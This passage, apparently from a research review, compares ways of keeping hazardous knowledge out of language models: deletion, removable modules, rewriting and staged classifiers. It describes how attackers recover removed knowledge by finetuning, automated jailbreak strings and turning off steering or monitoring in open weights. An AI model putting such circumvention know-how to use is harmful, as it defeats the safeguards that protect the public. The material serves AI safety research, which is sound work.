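Labeling tokens is difficult because a word such as "virus" can belong to medicine or computer security. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into patterns that people can often interpret. They found 600 patterns related to medicine in an existing model and labeled a token medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They also labeled neighboring tokens with weaker activity, so the method could mark all of "insert the catheter" and not just the last word. They then trained a classifier that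 needs much less compute to imitate these labels.

They tried two ways of filtering the labeled tokens. In masking, the model still reads the medical tokens as context but does not train to predict them. In removal, it sees a placeholder instead. They measured the effect with a compute slowdown:

slowdown = C(filtered) ÷ C(unfiltered).

C(filtered) is the computation used to train the filtered model, and C(unfiltered) is the smaller amount an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was over 7,000-fold for token removal and about 30-fold for document filtering. A model trained with token removal was therefore no better at predicting medical articles than an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation.

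The figure of 7,000 is probably rough, because it seems to depend on extending a trend beyond the measured range. In the kind of training the researchers used, computation grows roughly with the square of the number of parameters, so the matching unfiltered model would have about 20 million parameters, fewer than the smallest models in their main experiments.

Models trained with either kind of filtering also scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Claude judged token-filtered models' answers to ordinary health questions correct at most about a tenth as often as those of unfiltered models. Biology scores fell slightly, but scores in other subjects did not noticeably change.

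Rathi and Radford measured how hard it is to restore medical knowledge separately from the slowdown, by finetuning the models on medical articles until they matched an unfiltered model. They compared filtering with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a finished model's internal activity on a chosen subject. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with token removal needed 13 times as many tokens as the RMU model. The model trained with masking needed 3 times as many, and the one trained with document filtering needed 1.5 times as many.

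These ratios are harder to reconcile with the tenfold advantage that O'Brien and colleagues found for deleting documents. The two studies deleted different subjects and compared deletion with different safeguards. Rathi and Radford measured recovery by how well a model predicts medical articles, while O'Brien and colleagues measured it by the model's answers to biology questions. Both found that deletion lasts longer than later suppression, but how much longer seems to depend on the experiment.

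When Rathi and Radford randomly changed some of the labels used for token filtering, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by deleting more borderline tokens, but this also lowers performance on other subjects.

### Storing knowledge in removable parts of a model

Another approach is to let the model learn the hazardous subject, but store the knowledge in a part of the network that the developer can remove. *Beyond Data Filtering*, a paper by researchers at Anthropic, its fellowship program and other institutions, describes one such method. In a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia, the researchers reserved a small fraction of each layer for biology. Three rules controlled the training:

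- When a page was labeled as biology, only the reserved part changed.
- When a page was confidently labeled as something else, the reserved part was switched off, so the rest of the model learned to work without it.
- On all remaining pages, the whole model trained as usual.

After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero. At any given level of performance on other subjects, the model contained less biology knowledge than models trained with either of two document filters. The method slowed the learning of general knowledge by about 5% or 6%.

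The main advantage of training a subject into a reserved part of the model, then removing that part, is that the method can tolerate missed documents. Once the reserved part specializes in a subject, unlabeled pages on that subject also tend to change mostly that part. Researchers tested this by removing Spanish from a model trained on stories in English and Spanish, with 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, left unlabeled. After they removed the reserved part, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. Less than 1% of what it could have learned from the unlabeled text had leaked into the rest of the model. With document filtering, the model would have learned from all the missed text.

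The effect of removing the reserved weights was also hard to reverse with finetuning. The Wikipedia model needed 92 million tokens of biology text to match an unfiltered model, the same number as a model trained with the stricter document filter. The milder filter required 85 million tokens and RMU only 13 million. But the models were small, and the researchers measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could answer questions or help with a task.

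In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tested a related method on several subjects at once. They gave a model separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a relatively rare programming language. A developer could switch on the virology module for an approved laboratory and leave it off for everyone else. One training run covered every combination of modules, whereas filtering required a separate run for each version of the model. Before releasing open weights, a developer would have to delete the hazardous modules, since switching them off would leave the knowledge in the file.

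At 800 million parameters, the method came close to filtering in both what the model lost and what it kept. It did better than filtering when only half the training data had subject labels. The researchers measured this with a compute ratio, the share of its training that an ordinary model needs to predict a subject as well as the tested model does. For the removed subjects, the ratio was 0.60 with modules and 0.85 with filtering, where 1 would mean no removal.

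### Larger models and other subjects

So far, the evidence suggests that filtering works better as models grow, even though larger models may need fewer examples to learn a fact. Roland and colleagues trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters and found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models on the removed subjects widened with size. Rathi and Radford found the same for medicine.

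Roland and colleagues suggest that small models improve on every subject mainly by learning how language works, which they can do from any text. A larger unfiltered model learns more specialized knowledge, which a filtered model can't get from general text alone. The trend is encouraging, but the researchers trained only one model of each type at 2 billion parameters and above. The strongest commercial models are probably far larger, and they go through much more training after pretraining.

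Roland and colleagues used research papers as their cybersecurity text. Removing the cybersecurity module made the model worse at predicting those papers, but the researchers did not test whether it became worse at finding or exploiting software flaws. That skill also draws on ordinary code, and the core of the model trained on a large collection of code. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether filtering can limit offensive hacking without removing defensive skills.

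The filter in Anthropic's experiment covered chemical weapons, but Chen and colleagues published only a combined score for all the weapons subjects, so the result provides little information about chemistry alone.

Deletion has also worked for models trained on biological sequences. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* cites ESM3-open, whose developers left many viral proteins out of its training data. The model became much worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, with little loss on other proteins. It is still uncertain whether filtering becomes more effective as these models grow, as it did for language models.

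### Hazardous text in the prompt

Deleting a subject from the training data doesn't prevent a model from using a document about it. O'Brien and colleagues ran an open-book test in which the prompt included the abstract of a proxy biology paper, and the filtered models answered questions about it well.

This is a serious objection because many chatbots can search the web, and an attacker can paste documents into the prompt. Adding circuit breaking made models worse at using the abstracts, but only until the researchers finetuned the models.

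After deletion, an attacker must first find the right document. Deletion still protects against someone who doesn't know what to look for or can't tell a good source from a bad one. It protects less if the model's search tool can find and assess sources for the attacker.

The test also measured a fairly simple use of the text, finding a fact in an abstract. A model that can do this may still be unable to explain why a procedure failed or adapt it to different equipment. For example, a filtered model given a guide to lock-picking could repeat the steps but might fail to solve a problem the guide doesn't mention, such as a sticking pin. Rathi and Radford report that their filtered models almost always misused medical terms that appeared in a question. Those models were small, however, and a stronger one would probably make better use of an unfamiliar document.

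A company that keeps its weights private can add other protections. Rathi and Radford expect that a capable model without built-in knowledge of a subject would have to reason about it at length before answering, which would give a monitoring system more text in which to detect misuse. Anyone running an open-weight model can turn such a system off. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls filtering one of the most durable defenses for these models, but recommends combining it with others because it can't stop a model from using information supplied later.

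### Working out what the filter removed

A model might also infer deleted facts from the text that remains. If a developer deletes every page that gives the amount of salt in bread but keeps the recipes for pizza dough, a model could learn from those recipes to use about 2 g of salt per 100 g of flour and correctly infer that a loaf made with 500 g of flour needs 10 g. Like omission in a rewrite, deletion should work best for details that don't follow from a general rule.

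The results so far suggest that the tested models inferred little of what was removed. With the answer options hidden, O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models scored close to chance on proxy biology, although their training data still covered much other science. In both studies, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models also widened as the models grew, whereas it should have shrunk if larger models were better able to reconstruct a missing subject.

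In the token experiment, models that could read medical tokens as context relearned medicine with about a quarter as many tokens as models that saw only placeholders. Apparently, a model can learn something useful from a passage even if it is never trained to predict the hazardous words in it. A developer who wants to remove a procedure should therefore delete it from the text the model reads, not just exclude it from the training loss.

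Rathi and Radford warn that the scaling trend could reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter misses. None of these experiments tested a model that reasons at length before answering, as many commercial models now do. Such a model would have a better chance of working out a missing step.

### How much the tests can show

Most of these results come from measuring how well a model predicts text or answers multiple-choice questions. Clues in the answer options can inflate a filtered model's score. A model that fails the questions might still help with a practical problem they don't cover.

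O'Brien and colleagues also built their filter from papers that overlap with WMDP's questions, so the filter may remove the knowledge in the test more thoroughly than other hazardous biology. Chen and colleagues similarly compared their classifiers on documents that Claude had generated from WMDP questions. A fairer test would use questions written by specialists who had no access to the filter or the documents used to build it.

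The same overlap made the finetuning test harder for the filtered models, because O'Brien and colleagues retrained them on papers closely related to the test questions. An actual attacker might have less suitable material. But the researchers say a different attack could probably recover more than theirs did, so the measured resistance is not guaranteed to hold against other attacks.

Deletion lowered scores when the answer options were hidden, made models worse at predicting specialist text, and led to much worse answers to open health questions. Weaknesses in the multiple-choice format can't explain all of these results.

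The tests are weaker evidence of how much protection deletion would give in a current commercial model. O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model contained far less biological knowledge than such a model, so it probably couldn't have helped an attacker much anyway. To measure how much help deletion prevents, researchers would have to filter the training data of a much stronger model and compare how well people complete practical tasks with the filtered and unfiltered versions.

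## Deleting and rewriting compared in controlled training runs

Deleting documents about a hazardous subject reduces what a model knows about it, but that doesn't show that rewriting them would do worse. A fair comparison needs models that differ only in how the developer treated the same documents. Maini and colleagues came closest to this, and found that rewriting reduced compliance with harmful requests more than deletion did, but they didn't measure how much the models knew. Other results suggest that deletion works better against technical knowledge than against bad behavior, but no one seems to have run a controlled comparison of the two methods that measures knowledge.

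### Results for each version of the training data

Maini and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on several versions of one corpus. The attack success rates below were measured on four standard sets of harmful prompts, after refusal training and the further finetuning on school mathematics. From the third row on, each version adds something to the one above it.

| Training text | Attack success rate | Change |
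|---|---|---|
| Raw data | 38.8% | |
| Safest documents only | 43.8% | +5.0 points |
| Plus rewrites of milder harmful documents | 33.6% | −10.2 points |
| Plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% | −8.5 points |
| Plus moral lessons | 20.0% | −5.1 points |
| Plus warning tags | About 8% | About −12 points |

The last row corresponds to the headline figure of 8.4%. Some of the improvement appeared before any refusal training. When the researchers gave base models the beginning of a harmful text to continue, the model with ordinary pretraining complied 44% of the time and the safety-pretrained model 11%.

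The researchers credit the moral lessons with the largest gain, but that step produced the smallest of the four reductions. The order of the steps may also affect the size of each reduction, since no model received refusal dialogues without rewrites. Each step also added synthetic text, and the experiment had no control model with the same amount of harmless synthetic text, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the safety content.

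The tags complicate the comparison further, because the model with the lowest attack success rate, about 8%, had also trained on original harmful text. Maini and colleagues do not make clear whether they used Safe Beam Search to get that figure. If they did, part of the last improvement came from the decoding method rather than the training text.

Sam and colleagues introduced the same rewritten data at different points in pretraining. The model that never received it was the least safe base model, which supports the original result. They also tried an attack that automatically searches for a string of text that makes a model comply. With ordinary decoding, it made no noticeable difference to this attack whether a model received the safety data from the start of pretraining, later, or never. The benefit of rewriting therefore depends on how someone attacks the model, even in tests of behavior.

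### What an attack success rate leaves out

A harmful answer helps an attacker only if the model complies and the answer is correct:

P(useful answer) = P(complies) × P(correct, given that it complies).

An attack success rate mostly measures how often a model answers harmful requests. Suppose one model answers 40% of requests for lock-picking instructions, but only 5% of its answers would open a lock, so it gives useful instructions 2% of the time. A second model answers only 8% of requests, but 90% of its answers work, so it gives useful instructions 7.2% of the time. The second model looks five times safer by attack success rate, but it gives useful instructions more than three times as often.

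The difference grows once an attacker removes the refusals. Both models then answer every request, so their usefulness depends only on the second factor, which is 5% for one and 90% for the other. The fall from 38.8% to 8.4% is good evidence that the model's propensity changed, but its technical knowledge could have risen, fallen or stayed the same.

The general benchmarks in *Safety Pretraining* don't show whether the models differed in hazardous knowledge. All the models scored between 27.1% and 28.8% on MMLU, where guessing would score 25%. Models this weak probably know so little specialist science that a test of hazardous knowledge would have found few differences between them.

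Adding the safety data to the safest documents slightly lowered the trivia score in that experiment but roughly doubled it, to 12.7%, in the follow-up by Sam and colleagues. The score was 10.0% when they introduced the safety data after 20% of pretraining and 5.8% when they waited until 60%, which was no better than never introducing it. Because the amount of synthetic text also varied, these results show little about how well rewrites preserve facts, let alone procedures.

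### Toxic text that made models easier to control

Independent work supports the idea that a model needs some exposure to harm. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with about 1 billion parameters on roughly 20 billion tokens of clean web text. To some of the training sets they added posts from the forum 4chan, which made up to 25% of the text. They kept the amount of clean text constant, so that a model with more toxic text did not have less of everything else.

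The researchers then tried several ways to make the models less toxic. One was activation steering, which finds a direction in a model's internal activity that separates toxic from harmless text and shifts the activity away from the toxic side as the model writes. The table shows toxicity scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, for one of their two test sets.

| Method applied after pretraining | Clean text only | With 10% toxic text |
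|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respectful answers | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Finetuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Finetuning on preferences between answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Adding toxic text to the training corpus made the untreated model more toxic but every treated model less toxic. Stronger steering does not fully explain this advantage, because weak steering of the model trained with toxic text gave a lower toxicity score than strong steering of the clean model, and did less damage to predictions on ordinary text. For most methods, the benefit was greatest when toxic text made up 10% or 15% of the corpus.

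Li and colleagues explain this through overlapping concepts. A network has fewer internal dimensions than concepts to represent, so some concepts must share directions. If vᵢ is the direction for concept i, with length 1, its entanglement is its largest overlap with any other concept:

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all j ≠ i.

An entanglement of 0 means the concept has a direction to itself, and 1 means it shares one completely. Some overlap is unavoidable when a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. In the researchers' toy network, which has 12 concepts in 4 dimensions, at least one pair must overlap by √(8/44), or about 0.43. When the researchers gave this network more examples of a rare pattern, the pattern's entanglement fell. A language model trained on little abusive text may likewise represent toxicity along directions it also uses for unrelated concepts, so steering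 it away from toxicity would disturb those concepts too.

This result supports keeping some toxic text, but not rewriting in particular, because the researchers used the original posts. It also depends on steering the model after pretraining. Someone who runs an open-weight model without steering gets the version that scores 49.5, which is worse than a model trained only on clean text. If dangerous procedures behaved the same way, keeping them in the corpus would produce a model that was easier to steer away from the subject but contained more knowledge of it, and an attacker with the weights would skip the steering.

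### Attacks on a filtered model

In an appendix to *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues compared two models from *Safety Pretraining*, one trained on ordinary data and one on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. They did not test a model trained on rewrites.

The researchers attacked each model with prompts full of harmful examples, an automatically optimized string of text, changes to its internal activity, and two forms of finetuning on 3,900 harmful examples. GPT-4o then graded the answers to 250 new requests for correctness and specificity as well as refusal, so the score is closer to a measure of usefulness than an ordinary attack success rate is. But a low score could still mean either that the model lacks the knowledge or that it tends to withhold it.

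On average, the filtered model was only slightly more resistant to finetuning than the ordinary one, and it was substantially more vulnerable to prompts with harmful examples. The finetuning lasted only 1,218 steps. In the researchers' main experiment, by contrast, the effect of deleting biology text lasted through 10,000 steps of finetuning.

Circuit breaking protected both models from these attacks, although it was less durable than deletion in the biology experiment. Deletion therefore looks stronger for biology and circuit breaking for general compliance, but the appendix includes no test of circuit breaking against finetuning on harmless text.

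### Why knowledge and propensity may respond differently

O'Brien and colleagues speculate that exposure to harmful text helps only with propensities, such as toxicity or a willingness to attempt harmful requests, which don't require precise knowledge. They also suspect that a model learns precise scientific and engineering facts from a small subset of its training documents, so a developer can remove those facts by removing the documents.

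The number of documents could affect how well filtering works. Suppose 50 pages describe a procedure and a filter catches 98% of them. On average, one page remains, which may be too few for the model to retain the procedure. If 10 million pages contain insults, the same filter leaves 200,000. The model also learns about insults from novels, court reports and other text that the filter isn't designed to remove.

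Propensities also generalize in a way that facts don't. A few hundred rude answers about cooking and sport could teach a model to answer gardening questions rudely. But learning that a loaf needs 10 g of salt doesn't reveal how much yeast it needs. An attacker can therefore restore a propensity with examples from other subjects, but has to supply each missing fact. This would explain why finetuning on mathematics was enough to bring back compliance with harmful requests, while finetuning on Wikipedia did not bring back deleted biology.

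The experiments with biology and medicine support the explanation, as do both studies of general harm. But those studies also differ in other ways, including model size and the tests the researchers used. A weaker filter is less likely to explain the difference, since the safety scores and the biology keywords each caught at least 95% of their targets in the researchers' own tests.

Finetuning a model into an assistant may be another part of the explanation. It teaches the model to do what users ask, so the model may learn to comply with harmful requests however carefully the developer filtered the pretraining text. But finetuning can't be the whole explanation, because Sam and colleagues found that the safe-only model was already the least safe before it became an assistant.

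Evidence that deletion can durably remove a propensity would count against the explanation. Rathi and Radford expect their results for dangerous capabilities to extend to filtering out text that makes a model misaligned, meaning inclined to act against its developer's intentions. They have not tested this, but if it worked, it would show that deletion works for at least some propensities. Evidence that a model retains precise facts after the few documents that state them are deleted would also count against the explanation.

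The number of documents might also matter more than the type of behavior. Researchers could test this by planting two invented facts and two odd habits in a corpus, such as ending every letter with a remark about the weather. One fact and one habit would appear in 50 documents, and the others in 50,000. If deleting 98% of each set removes the rare fact and the rare habit but neither of the common ones, frequency explains the result. If it removes both facts but neither habit, the distinction between knowledge and propensity explains the result better.

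### Refusals that hide knowledge

There is a stronger argument for keeping hazardous knowledge in an experiment from *Mark, Don't Erase* (Lee, Han and Yun, July 2026). The researchers further trained finished assistants on general text and 5,000 of the proxy biology papers that accompany WMDP, putting a special marker before the more hazardous sentences. They then finetuned the models to give hazardous answers when the marker was present and to refuse the same questions when it was absent. In normal use, the company serving the model never supplies the marker.

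A model with 14 billion parameters scored 17.9% on WMDP's biology questions, down from 79.2%. The new score is below the 25% expected from guessing because a refusal counts as a wrong answer. The model's average score on ordinary biology, virology and non-scientific subjects fell only from 79.7% to 74.2%. A model that learned only to refuse averaged 47.9% on these subjects because it also refused many harmless questions.

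The researchers measure this problem with

selectivity = 1 − (refusal rate on ordinary virology ÷ refusal rate on hazardous biology).

A model that refuses both kinds of question equally often scores 0, and one that refuses only the hazardous kind scores 1. To see whether knowledge affects selectivity, the researchers varied the share of hazardous answers in the finetuning data that were correct, from 30% to 100%. Across 24 training runs, models that retained more accurate hazardous knowledge tended to refuse more selectively, with a rank correlation of 0.54.

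This seems to conflict with Rathi and Radford's finding that models with medical tokens removed learned to refuse health questions well. The results may differ because the tasks differ in difficulty. A model can distinguish a subject absent from its training data from the subjects it was trained on, but distinguishing hazardous virology from ordinary virology may require knowledge of both. Deletion could therefore make a model's refusals less precise near the boundary of the deleted subject. The 2026 experiment doesn't test this directly, because its models had all learned biology in pretraining and it included neither deletion nor rewriting.

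The method also assumes that attackers can't get the weights, because the knowledge is still in the model. The researchers could measure it by placing the marker before the model's answer. A score of 17.9% on a test of hazardous knowledge therefore doesn't show that a model lacks that knowledge. Any comparison of deletion with rewriting needs a way to tell a missing fact from a refused answer.

### The missing experiment

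A limited search for experiments from 2026 that train matched models on deleted and rewritten versions of the same hazardous or proxy documents, and then test the models' knowledge, found none. Such an experiment could extend the three-model test of a rewrite described earlier to four models:

| Model | What it reads about each procedure | Recall of the details if the claim is right |
|---|---|---|
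| Raw | The original documents | High |
| Deleted | Nothing | Close to guessing |
| Reframed, details kept | Lessons and warnings with every quantity and step | Close to the raw model, possibly higher |
| Reframed, details omitted | The same lessons without the chosen quantities and steps | Close to the deleted model |

For a bread recipe, the two kinds of lesson would be identical except that one would specify 10 g of salt and the other would only list salt as an ingredient. Comparing models trained on each kind would show the effect of the details. The effect of the new framing and wording would show up in a comparison between the model trained on the detailed lessons and the one trained on the raw text. Before training, the researchers would have to check that each set of rewrites keeps or omits the right details.

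All four models should train on the same number of tokens. In the deleted model's corpus, lessons of similar length on unrelated harmless subjects should replace the deleted text. Otherwise, the reframed models would train on more synthetic lessons, and any difference in results could come from the quality or format of those lessons. Everything else, including the order of the other documents, should be the same.

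The researchers could invent the procedures, as in the experiments on how models learn facts. Invented procedures would appear nowhere else in the corpus, and the researchers could choose how many pages describe each one (1, 10 or 100, for example). But invented procedures may be easier or harder to learn than real science, so a second version of the experiment should use proxy biology.

The models would need at least several billion parameters, because Lee, Huang and colleagues found that new document formats helped, but not in their smallest model.

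The number of test questions also matters. With the answer options hidden, the unfiltered model trained by O'Brien and colleagues got 36.3% of 1,076 biology questions right, about 11 points above guessing. If two models score around 36% and 32% on that many questions, the 95% margin of error for the difference is

1.96 × √(0.36 × 0.64 ÷ 1,076 + 0.32 × 0.68 ÷ 1,076) ≈ 4 points.

A rewrite that gave a third of deletion's protection would lower the score by less than 4 points, so this test could easily miss the effect. Comparing the models question by question would reduce the margin of error somewhat, but the experiment would still benefit from more questions or a model with more knowledge to begin with.

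The amount of training required is probably one reason nobody has run this comparison. Training four models like those in *Deep Ignorance* from scratch would take 2,200 billion tokens. A smaller experiment could pretrain one model on 500 billion filtered tokens, make four copies and give each copy a different version of the procedures during a final 50 billion tokens of annealing. That would take 700 billion tokens in total, but the result would apply only to documents a model sees late in pretraining.

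### Tests of recall, refusal and relearning

Before any refusal training, the researchers should give the models closed-book tests, which the models answer from memory. As in the three-model test, the questions should cover exact details and offer no answer options. An open-book version, with the relevant passage in the prompt, would serve as a control. If a model fails that version too, the question format may be the problem.

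Next, the researchers should give all four models the same assistant training, then test them with harmful requests and with harmless questions on related subjects. They should repeat these tests after finetuning the models on school mathematics. The results would show whether rewriting improves behavior, as Maini and colleagues found, and how many unnecessary refusals it causes.

The last test is relearning, which imitates an attacker who finetunes an open-weight model. The results depend heavily on how relearning is measured. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well their models predicted medical articles. Their largest filtered model matched an unfiltered one after 0.10 million tokens of finetuning, roughly the length of a novel, and the model they had also trained not to predict medical text did so after 2.09 million. O'Brien and colleagues tested answers to biology questions, and their filtered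 models still resisted relearning after 300 million tokens. A model might get better at predicting medical articles by picking up their style and vocabulary, long before it learns many facts.

The researchers should measure relearning speed by the number of tokens a model needs before it answers questions as well as the raw model did. They could finetune each model on half of the procedures and test it on both halves. Answers about the first half would show how fast the model learns facts that an attacker supplies. Improvement on the second half would suggest that the knowledge was already in the weights, since the finetuning data doesn't contain it. The model trained without the deleted text provides the baseline, because any improvement it shows on the second half must come from general practice with the task or from inference.

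### Results that would refute the claim

Suppose the raw model answers 60% of the closed-book questions correctly, the deleted model 20%, and the details-kept model 55%. Deletion has then lowered the score by 40 points and reframing by 5, so reframing provides one eighth of deletion's protection. This would support the claim that reframing leaves technical knowledge largely intact. A details-kept score above 60% would support it more strongly, because it would mean the lessons taught the procedures better than the original documents did.

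A score of 25% would be strong evidence against the claim, since reframing would then provide seven eighths of deletion's protection while leaving every detail in the text. The effect would also have to last through relearning to refute the claim. If the details-kept model improved much more than the deleted model on the second half of the procedures, the new framing would only have made the knowledge harder to reach, and an attacker with the weights could still recover it. If both models still scored near chance on that half, the claim would be wrong, at least for procedures and models of the kind tested.

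The refusal tests can't refute the claim, because the model trained on lessons that keep the details might refuse every harmful request and still retain every procedure. They would help a developer choose between the model trained after deletion and the one trained on lessons without the details. If both contained equally little of the knowledge but the second behaved better, the developer would have good reason to prefer rewriting, provided that the rewriter reliably left the details out.

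The researchers should report the results separately for procedures that appear on 1, 10 and 100 pages, because the claim might hold only for well-documented ones.

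## Pipelines that delete a narrow core and rewrite the text around it

Deletion and rewriting suit different material, so a developer could use both on the same corpus, deleting technical content that could help an attacker and rewriting hateful or criminal text that contains none. Researchers have tested several steps of this plan separately, but apparently not together.

### From two scores to a finished corpus

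The process starts with two scores for every document. One is for technical hazard, which depends on whether someone could use the content to carry out an attack. The other is for tone, because a dangerous methods section can be perfectly polite and a racist rant can contain no instructions at all. Together, the scores determine the treatment:

| | Harmless tone | Harmful tone |
|---|---|---|
| Low technical hazard | Keep | Rewrite |
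| High technical hazard | Delete the hazardous core | Delete the hazardous core, then rewrite the rest |

For example, a forum post might mock a neighbor and give instructions for picking his lock. The developer would first delete the instructions, and a rewriter would then turn the rest into a lesson about burglary. The developer would also delete such instructions from a neutral locksmith's manual, but could keep its chapter on the history of locks.

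Deleting the steps before rewriting is safer than instructing the rewriter to leave them out. A rewriter given the whole post may copy some of the steps despite its instructions. If the steps have already been deleted, it can restore only what it learned in its own training.

The developer then checks each rewrite for details that should have been removed and discards any that still contain them. Finally, the developer adds harmless text on nearby subjects to replace what was removed, so that the model doesn't lose too much knowledge of ordinary biology or chemistry.

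| Step | What researchers have tested | What is still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Score hazard and tone | Filtering by subject (O'Brien and colleagues) and sorting mainly by tone (Maini and colleagues) | Using both scores on one corpus |
| Delete the core | Deleting whole documents or single tokens | Deleting a passage and rewriting what is left |
| Rewrite harmful text | The effect on refusals | The effect on technical knowledge |
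| Check for leaks | General checks for lost or invented content | Checks for hazardous details |
| Replace what was removed | Use in the annealing phase (O'Brien and colleagues) | Measuring its effect separately |

Finding the core inside a document may not require experts to mark every word. Rathi and Radford trained token classifiers on labels that applied to entire sentences or documents, and these filtered only slightly worse than classifiers trained on detailed labels. But their subject was medicine, which is easier to recognize than the few passages of a biology paper that could help an attacker.

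### Why most flagged documents are harmless

Hazardous documents are rare, so even an accurate classifier mostly flags harmless ones. Suppose 10,000 of the 100 million documents in a hypothetical corpus are hazardous, and a classifier catches 95% of them (its recall) but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It would flag 9,500 hazardous documents and about 1 million harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
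|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | 9,500 | 500 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | 98,990,100 |

The classifier flags about 1 million documents, and only 0.94% of them are hazardous. Deleting every flagged document would remove just 1% of the corpus, but the false positives would probably cluster in subjects that resemble the target. If the corpus had 2 million biology documents and nearly all the false positives were among them, the filter would delete about half of the biology documents.

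A second classifier can examine the flagged documents before the developer deletes anything. Each stage changes the odds that a flagged document is hazardous:

odds after a stage = odds before it × (recall ÷ false-positive rate).

The next table assumes that the developer deletes a document only if every stage flags it, and that the stages err independently. The odds start at 1 to 9,999. A flag from a stage with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate multiplies them by 95, to about 1 to 105 after the first stage and 0.9 to 1 after the second.

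| Number of stages | Documents deleted | Share that are hazardous | Hazardous documents missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,009,400 | 0.9% | 500 |
| 2 | 19,024 | 47% | 975 |
| 3 | 8,674 | 99% | 1,426 |

The second stage saves about 990,000 harmless documents but misses another 475 hazardous ones. To limit these misses, a developer should set the first stage to catch nearly all hazardous documents, even if it also flags many harmless ones, and leave finer distinctions to later stages. Staging also makes it practical to use a better classifier. If a large model uses 100 times as much compute per document as the first classifier, running it on the flagged 1% takes about as much compute as the entire first stage.

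Real classifiers make correlated mistakes. Both stages may flag a harmless review of virus research or miss an oddly worded protocol. The second stage would then correct fewer false alarms than the table shows.

O'Brien and colleagues staged their biology filter this way, with the keyword list first and the classifier second. A full run took about a day and a half on 80 graphics processors. They preferred deleting too much to missing hazardous text, and note that more stages could improve precision.

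Recall is difficult to measure on a real corpus because hazardous documents are rare, which is also why precision is low. In the example, only one in about 198,000 unflagged documents is hazardous, so an expert reading a random sample might never find one. A developer could instead plant documents with known labels and count how many the filter catches, but this would measure recall only for documents like the planted ones.

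### How leaking rewrites can undo the deletion

Suppose the developer rewrites some of the hazardous documents that the filter detects. The number of texts with hazardous details that remain in the corpus, here called surviving exposures, is

surviving exposures = N[(1 − r) + r × q × l × k].

N is the number of hazardous documents, r is the filter's recall, and q is the share of detected documents that the developer rewrites instead of deleting. The leak rate l is the share of rewrites that contain a forbidden detail, and k is the number of rewrites per document. The term 1 − r is the share of hazardous documents that the filter misses, which stay in the corpus unchanged.

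This calculation is also illustrative. With N = 10,000, r = 0.95, q = 0.2, l = 0.3 and k = 12, the filter misses 500 documents and detects 9,500. The developer rewrites 1,900 of these 12 times each, which produces 22,800 new texts, and 6,840 of them leak. In total, 7,340 exposures survive, compared with 500 if the developer had deleted every detected document.

| Treatment of detected documents | Surviving exposures |
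|---|---|
| Delete all of them | 500 |
| Rewrite 20% once each | 1,070 |
| Rewrite 20% 12 times each, with a check that removes 90% of leaking texts | 1,184 |
| Rewrite 20% 12 times each, without a check | 7,340 |
| Rewrite all of them 12 times each, without a check | 34,700 |

In the last row, the corpus ends up with more than three times as many hazardous texts as it started with. Each detected document adds q × l × k leaking texts on average, which is 0.72 with the original numbers and 3.6 in the last row. If this product is above 1, a more accurate detector makes the result worse, because it sends more documents to the rewriter.

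Twelve rewrites per document is a pessimistic assumption. Maini and colleagues made one rewrite of each page, and Moonshot made at most two. The 30% leak rate is a guess, since no one has published a measured rate for hazardous details. The rate should be lower if the developer deletes the core before rewriting the text.

The formula counts texts and doesn't measure how much a model learns from them. A leaking rewrite may contain only one quantity from a long procedure, while a document the filter missed contains the whole procedure. But varied wording can make the surviving details easier for the model to recall. The comparison between 7,340 and 500 therefore doesn't mean that the model would know roughly 15 times as much.

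### Checking a rewrite for leaks

A leak check starts with a list of details the rewrite should not contain, such as the 10 g of salt in the bread recipe. A program can search for "10 g" but would miss "two level teaspoons" or "one fiftieth of the weight of the flour".

Asking a language model questions would catch more of these leaks. The model could answer "How much salt goes into the dough?" once with the rewrite and once without it. If it gets the amount right only with the rewrite, the rewrite has leaked it. The answer without the rewrite is necessary because the model may already know the recipe.

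A model that can already recall the amount would answer correctly both times, so its answers would not reveal the leak. A model trained on filtered text would be a better choice. The filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues trained recalled little proxy biology but answered well when a passage in the prompt contained the answer.

Different rewrites of a procedure may leak different details, so the checker should also read them all together and try to reconstruct the original. If it can recover too much, the developer can discard some or all of the rewrites. The check can be strict because discarding a harmless rewrite by mistake does little damage.

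How low does the leak rate have to be? In the illustrative example, leaking rewrites add as many exposures as missed documents when

l = (1 − r) ÷ (r × q × k) = 0.05 ÷ 2.28 ≈ 2.2%.

Experts can test whether a rewriter meets this standard by checking a random sample of its rewrites. If they find no leaks among n rewrites, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below roughly 3 ÷ n. They would therefore need about 140 rewrites without a leak. A sample that size measures the leak rate but doesn't find the leaks in the rest of the corpus, so the developer still has to run the automatic check on every rewrite.

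The list of forbidden details would itself be dangerous, because it would collect the most useful parts of many documents in one file. Only a few people should have access to it, and the developer should keep it out of future training data.

### Keeping risky text in view without training on it

Instead of deleting or rewriting risky text, Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, propose leaving it in the corpus but not training the model to produce it. They call the method SLUNG (Selective Loss to Understand but Not Generate).

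A classifier first labels every token as low-risk or high-risk. Training then minimizes

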